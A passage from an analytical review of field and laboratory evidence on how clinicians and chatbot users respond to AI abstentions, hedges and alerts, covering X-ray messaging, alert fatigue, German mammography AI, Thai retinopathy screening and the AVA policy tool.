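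These results are a reason to explain abstentions, at least while they are rare. In Nahar and colleagues' study, explanations lost most of their benefit when abstentions were frequent. The results are weak evidence about reliance, because nobody in these studies had to make a decision after the refusal, and a frustrating message could still lead to a careful decision. The hospital message "the model defers to you" gave no reason, and the problem with it was missed treatments, which a satisfaction rating would not reveal.

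The conversations Biswas and Lin studied offer some evidence of what people do after a refusal. When users were looking for information, refusals were associated more with challenging the chatbot than with checking. Arguing may get a better answer if the refusal was a mistake, but if the model lacks the knowledge, arguing until it answers defeats the purpose of the abstention.

### Three messages for one scan

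Consider the four-month-old girl whose healthy thymus the adult X-ray software marked as diseased, with a score of 88%. Suppose that the designer can choose among three messages:

- "Low confidence", next to the 88%.
- "Unlike the training images: child, not adult", next to the 88%.
- "No prediction given; this says nothing about the diagnosis", in place of the 88%.

Nobody has compared these messages on X-rays, but the experiments allow a rough calculation. Let w be the share of such scans on which the AI is wrong, g the gain in right decisions on those scans, and l the loss on scans where the AI is right. The message then changes the number of right decisions per 100 scans by

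100 × (w·g − (1 − w)·l).

The values of g and l for "low confidence" come from the two hedges in Kim and colleagues' study. Those for the second message come from the precise descriptions in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, the closest available measurement of specific information. Those for the third come from the diagnoses in Jabbour and colleagues' hospital study, where hiding wrong predictions gained 8 points and hiding right ones would have lost 6. The software was wrong on about 10% of all the children's scans and about 25% of those from children aged two or under. The last column shows a much weaker AI.

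| Message | AI wrong on 10% | AI wrong on 25% | AI wrong on 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Low confidence" (first-person hedge) | −1.9 | −0.2 | +2.7 |
| "Low confidence" (impersonal hedge) | −9.0 | −5.0 | +1.8 |
| "Unlike the training images: child, not adult" | +1.8 | +5.0 | +10.4 |
| "No prediction given; this says nothing about the diagnosis" | −4.6 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

The figures for "low confidence" come from a direct measurement of how hedges affect people, but those people were lay readers of chatbot replies. Applying the figures here relies on the inference that a two-word label beside a number works like a hedge in a sentence. For this scan, "low confidence" also looks like a contradiction beside "88%", and it is inaccurate, because the detector measured how unfamiliar the image is and the model itself was quite confident.

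The second message has the best figures, but their basis is the weakest. In the puzzle, the description covered what the AI had done, which people could compare with what they wanted. "Child, not adult" describes the input instead. Results from closer precedents are mixed. A message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms moved people further from a model's inflated price, but people who could see why a model had mislabeled squirrels corrected slightly fewer of its errors. The idea that the message would help a radiologist anticipate the software's mistake on this scan is an inference.

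Radiologists can see that the patient is a baby, so the only new information in the message is that the software was trained only on scans of adults. A hospital could use the patient's recorded age to decide when to show this message, without any detector. A scan that is unusual for a less obvious reason would be harder to label.

For the third message, there is randomized evidence that hiding wrong predictions prevents unneeded treatment, which is the danger in the girl's case. The words after the semicolon are meant to stop people from reading the missing prediction as a "no". Their effect has to be inferred, and the evidence is not encouraging. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to show that they understood this before they began, and they still missed more needed treatments than clinicians without AI. A reminder at each abstention might work better than one at the start,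 but nobody has tested it.

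## Evidence from systems in use

Records of how doctors, nurses and chatbot users respond to warnings during other work reflect the conditions designers must plan for better than short experiments do. But hardly anyone randomizes who gets a warning at work, so other explanations are harder to rule out. None of the systems described here flagged an unfamiliar input and still showed an output for it. The closest is an eye-screening program in Thailand that rejected photographs of lower quality than those in its training data.

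### Reminders and drug alerts in New York clinics

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed three and a half years of records from a network of primary care clinics in and around New York City. The clinics' software showed alerts about drug allergies and interactions, as well as reminders of recommended care, such as an overdue vaccine, usually when a clinician opened a patient's record. The 112 clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

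The researchers tested two explanations of alarm fatigue. If overload is the cause, clinicians should be less likely to accept an alert when they get more alerts per visit or when more of those alerts are uninformative. If desensitization is the cause, they should accept a new alert often at first and less often as the months pass.

The results fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each extra reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders.

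The 30% figure implies a limit on useful reminders, if it is causal and holds at every level. With n reminders per visit, the number that clinicians accept is proportional to

n × 0.7ⁿ,

which peaks at n = 2.8. The median clinician received 3.2. Going from 3.2 to 4.2 would reduce the number accepted by about 8%, so the clinics may already have been past the point where an extra reminder helped.

There are good reasons to doubt that this association is causal, though. A clinician who has time to act on only a fixed number of reminders would accept a 24% smaller share at 4.2 per visit than at 3.2, without paying any less attention. Low acceptance may also cause repeats, because a dismissed reminder will often come back at the next visit. And clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often, by a factor of 1.9 for each additional alert, which is the opposite of what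 overload predicts. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many drugs, explains this. If so, it could also have distorted the other estimates.

The records also don't show whether clinicians were right to dismiss an alert, but they do show that repeating it rarely changed their minds. After dismissing a drug alert once, clinicians dismissed 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, so the clinics could have dropped these repeats with almost no effect on clinicians' decisions. For reminders, the figure was 88%, so about one repeat in eight succeeded, perhaps because a later visit left more time for the vaccine or test.

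The evidence against desensitization is more limited. Only six new reminders ran long enough to analyze, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one. That one was for flu vaccines, and the researchers think patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But these clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have been desensitized before the new reminders arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

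Newer hospital studies mostly find that too many alerts do harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from monitors that patients wear. Thirty found mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms or switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study by Slight and colleagues in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study looked at a single point in time and relied partly on nurses' own accounts, so the busiest wards may have had both more alerts and more tired nurses.

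Staff members' own reports of alert fatigue can be misleading. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff reported less fatigue from alerts of little use because they had stopped relying on those alerts. Others blamed bad timing. One interviewee, who opens a patient's chart with a specific goal in mind, said an alert about the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority at that moment.

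### Breast scans that an AI marks as normal, suspicious or neither

Drug alerts like those in the New York clinics typically follow fixed rules, but a German study of breast screening also gives an override rate for alerts from an AI model. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German program, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either finds them suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. The 119 radiologists in the study could choose for each woman whether to use viewing software with an AI called Vara.

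The AI scores each examination for how suspicious it looks and tags those with very low scores as "normal". If an examination scores very high but the radiologist has already judged it unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net outlines the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. The software leaves all other scans unmarked. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software.

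| The AI's mark | Share of examinations | Median reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 59.4% | 16 seconds |
| None | 39.1% | 30 seconds |
| Safety net | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They recalled slightly fewer women when using it (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3), though that difference could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so finding some of them may not benefit patients.

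The safety net appeared on 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts and rejected the other 52%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, which would explain most of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Diagnoses over the following two to three years will show more clearly whether radiologists were right to reject the other alerts.

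Radiologists acted on these alerts much more readily than the New York clinicians accepted reminders. One reason may be that the alerts were rare, appearing on about one examination in 117, while the median clinician got three reminders per visit. Each alert also pointed to a spot on an image that the radiologist could check immediately. The design resembles the apartment-price experiment in which people made their own estimates first, and Eisemann and colleagues argue that it limits over-reliance.

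The "normal" tag does the opposite. It indicates that radiologists can probably relax, and is the closest thing in the field to an endorsement. The AI also scored the scans of women whose radiologists didn't use its software, so we can compare examinations that it rated normal in both groups. We calculated the rates below from the study's counts, without adjustment.

| Examinations the AI rated normal | At least one radiologist used the AI software | Neither did |
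| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to the group for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled for tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

In the last row, radiologists found about half as many cancers once the AI had called the scans normal, which looks like an implied truth effect. But the difference rests on 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, and one this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Radiologists who saw the tag also sent just as many of these scans for discussion, which we would not expect if they had stopped looking carefully. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software, so the other could still catch what the first missed.

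The radiologists' freedom to choose their software could also have biased the comparison. They could see the tag in their worklist before opening a scan. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a scan tagged normal could have switched too, which would have moved cancers into the group read without AI. Eisemann and colleagues hadn't foreseen this behavior, so they reweighted the data to balance the groups by the pair of radiologists and the AI's rating. A placebo test then found almost no remaining bias, which makes the gain in detection fairly credible. But they could measure reading times only in the AI software, so it's unclear how much faster radiologists would have read the easy scans even without AI.

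In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and found 20 cancers among them. At the average of 39 seconds per scan, reading every normal-tagged scan once would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which come to light only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

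Thresholds also need checking at each new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a trial installation of Google's breast-screening AI at 12 sites in the UK, where the data differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

### Photographs that the AI would not read

A radiologist can still read a scan without the AI's help, but in the Thai eye-screening program nurses used the AI, and a specialist had to take over when it gave no result. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes to check for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist elsewhere to examine the pictures. Google's AI could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

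Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. To protect its accuracy, the system labeled photographs below a quality threshold "ungradable" and gave no result for them. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images, but nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The 2020 MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

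Under the original rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed the photograph showed a healthy eye, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs to get a result.

In the threshold rule from the theory section, c is the cost of checking a case. In a radiology department, c may be a minute of a radiologist's time. In these clinics, it was a day's travel and lost wages for the patient. The researchers eventually reduced c without changing the AI, by changing the study's rules so that specialists reviewed each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

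The study is good evidence of what can go wrong, but it can't show how much harm the rejections did, because it had no comparison clinics and the AI caused other problems. The system had to upload every photograph, which delayed screening where the internet was slow. One nurse said that they could screen only 10 patients in the first two hours. These accounts also don't include how many of the rejected photographs showed disease, so we can't tell how often the nurses were right that a referral was unnecessary.

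A larger study in Thailand, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, and specialists re-read every image as a precaution. The study referred 31.5% of patients for disease, poor vision or ungradable images, so it is unclear how many referrals were due to abstention alone. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, raises the open question of whether the AI makes judgments about ungradable images more objective.

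According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the system has screened more than 200,000 patients around the world. Google concluded that training data should have the same range of quality as images from real clinics. Training on such images could reduce rejections without lowering the standard for giving a result.

### What chatbot users type next

Evidence about chatbots comes from many more people but shows much less about each of them. Of the 489,283 answers that Biswas and Lin examined, 368,644 made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a reply that engaged with it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these.

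Biswas and Lin estimated that hedged wording raised the ratio of checking to accepting by 10% and the ratio of challenging to accepting by 4%, holding constant factors such as the topic, the chatbot and the length of the answer. Together, these increases would lift a scrutiny rate of 28.7% to only about 30%. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, hedges were associated with slightly more checking and 14% less challenging. Perhaps people are less inclined to argue with a chatbot that hedges, at least about a computer problem.

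Refusals had a larger association. When people were looking for information, a refusal was associated with an 83% higher ratio for checking and nearly triple the ratio for challenging. But this is weak evidence about abstentions. The analysis included only answers that contained a checkable claim, which would usually exclude a bare "I don't know". It also relied on searching for typical phrases, which can't reliably separate a safety refusal from a lack of knowledge.

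The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted the user's reaction better than the features of the answer did, though both sets of predictors performed poorly (AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.55). In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users scrutinized more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were almost three times as common when users asked for technical help as when they asked for help with writing. This may be partly because someone whose code fails finds out immediately that the answer was wrong.

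Because the logs don't record checks made outside the chat, someone who looked up a drug dose on another website and then continued the conversation counts as accepting the answer. Someone who gave up and left doesn't appear, because Biswas and Lin needed a next message to classify. The small association with hedging may also be an underestimate, because the method made errors in detecting hedges. In a check of about 20 answers it had marked as hedged, only 72% were.

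### Users who were told "I don't know"

Interviews can reveal some of what the logs don't record. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studies AVA, a tool that answers questions about development policy from a library of World Bank reports. After AVA drafts an answer, another model estimates how many of the answer's claims the reports support and how well the sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA says it doesn't know, gives a brief reason and suggests how to continue.

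More than 2,000 people used AVA between May and August 2025, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them. Most interviewees welcomed the abstentions. One said that "I don't know" was half of the answer they were looking for, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Two saw the abstentions as a weakness, and one of them said they would use Google if AVA kept giving no answer. Another interviewee found the wording rude and wanted AVA to suggest what they might have meant.

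How people feel about abstentions probably depends on how many they get. AVA abstained on 40% to 70% of questions when its library had about 50 reports. In July the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports without changing the threshold, and the rate fell below 10%. Karnatak and colleagues write that repeated abstentions had led some users to switch to other tools, but that users took abstentions as a sign of caution once the library was large enough. The timing fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that explanations make abstentions more acceptable mainly when abstentions are rare. However, users also got more and better answers after the expansion, which could have improved their opinion of AVA overall.

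The interviews probably make abstention look more popular than it is. The interviewees were volunteers, and users who left in frustration were unlikely to volunteer. Of all users, 73% tried AVA in only one session. Most of the research team worked at the World Bank, which ran the tool, and many interviewees had trusted World Bank reports long before AVA existed. The study randomized early access, but this tested the whole tool rather than its abstentions, and people with access did not report saving significantly more time.

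Some of the praise is worrying. One interviewee said that AVA "does not fabricate" and provides no data when it doesn't know, which is how a user might express the implied truth effect. Interviewees said they checked AVA's citations selectively, mostly when a claim was surprising or contained numbers, so they could easily miss a plausible error. Karnatak and colleagues warn that errors will remain and that people may stop checking a system that is usually right.

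### Where the field and the laboratory agree and where they clash

The clearest agreement is that people respond less to frequent, uninformative warnings. Laboratory studies found this for false alarms, and the clinic records are consistent with it. But the clinicians accepted far fewer alerts than most laboratory participants did. In the simulated chemical plant, people checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false, because a check took eight seconds and showed whether the alarm was real. A doctor reminded about a vaccine may have to discuss it with the patient and then order it. The German radiologists' alerts were more like those in the chemical plant, and the radiologists accepted about half of them, although only one in 11 uncovered a cancer. So it may be a mistake to set a limit on false flags without considering how long each one takes to check.

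Hedges seem to matter less in everyday use than in experiments. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges cut agreement with an AI by 6 percentage points, about four times the difference in the chatbot logs. Half of the AI's answers in that experiment were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than everyday users, who see hedges on many answers that turn out to be fine. The logs also leave out web searches, which could account for much of the gap.

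Evidence from the field adds little to the laboratory finding that clinicians missed more treatments after the AI abstained. In Thailand, a rule sent every ungradable case to a specialist, so nobody could take the missing result as a sign of health. The hospital experiment had no such safeguard, though the rule works only if patients travel to see the specialist.

The sharpest clash is over what people do when a system gives no answer. Participants in the abstention experiments could only decide the case themselves. At work, people also try again. Nurses retook or edited photographs, and one AVA user described rephrasing questions until the tool produced a result. Trying again is sensible if the new photograph is sharper or the new question clearer. But it also gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a detector wrongly accepts 10% of the inputs it should reject, and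 that each attempt is independent. After five attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Real attempts would be more alike than this, so the true figure is probably lower, but a threshold that looks strict in a test with one attempt per case may be lenient in a clinic where people can keep trying. A designer could limit repeated attempts by counting them and sending the case to a specialist after the second or third.
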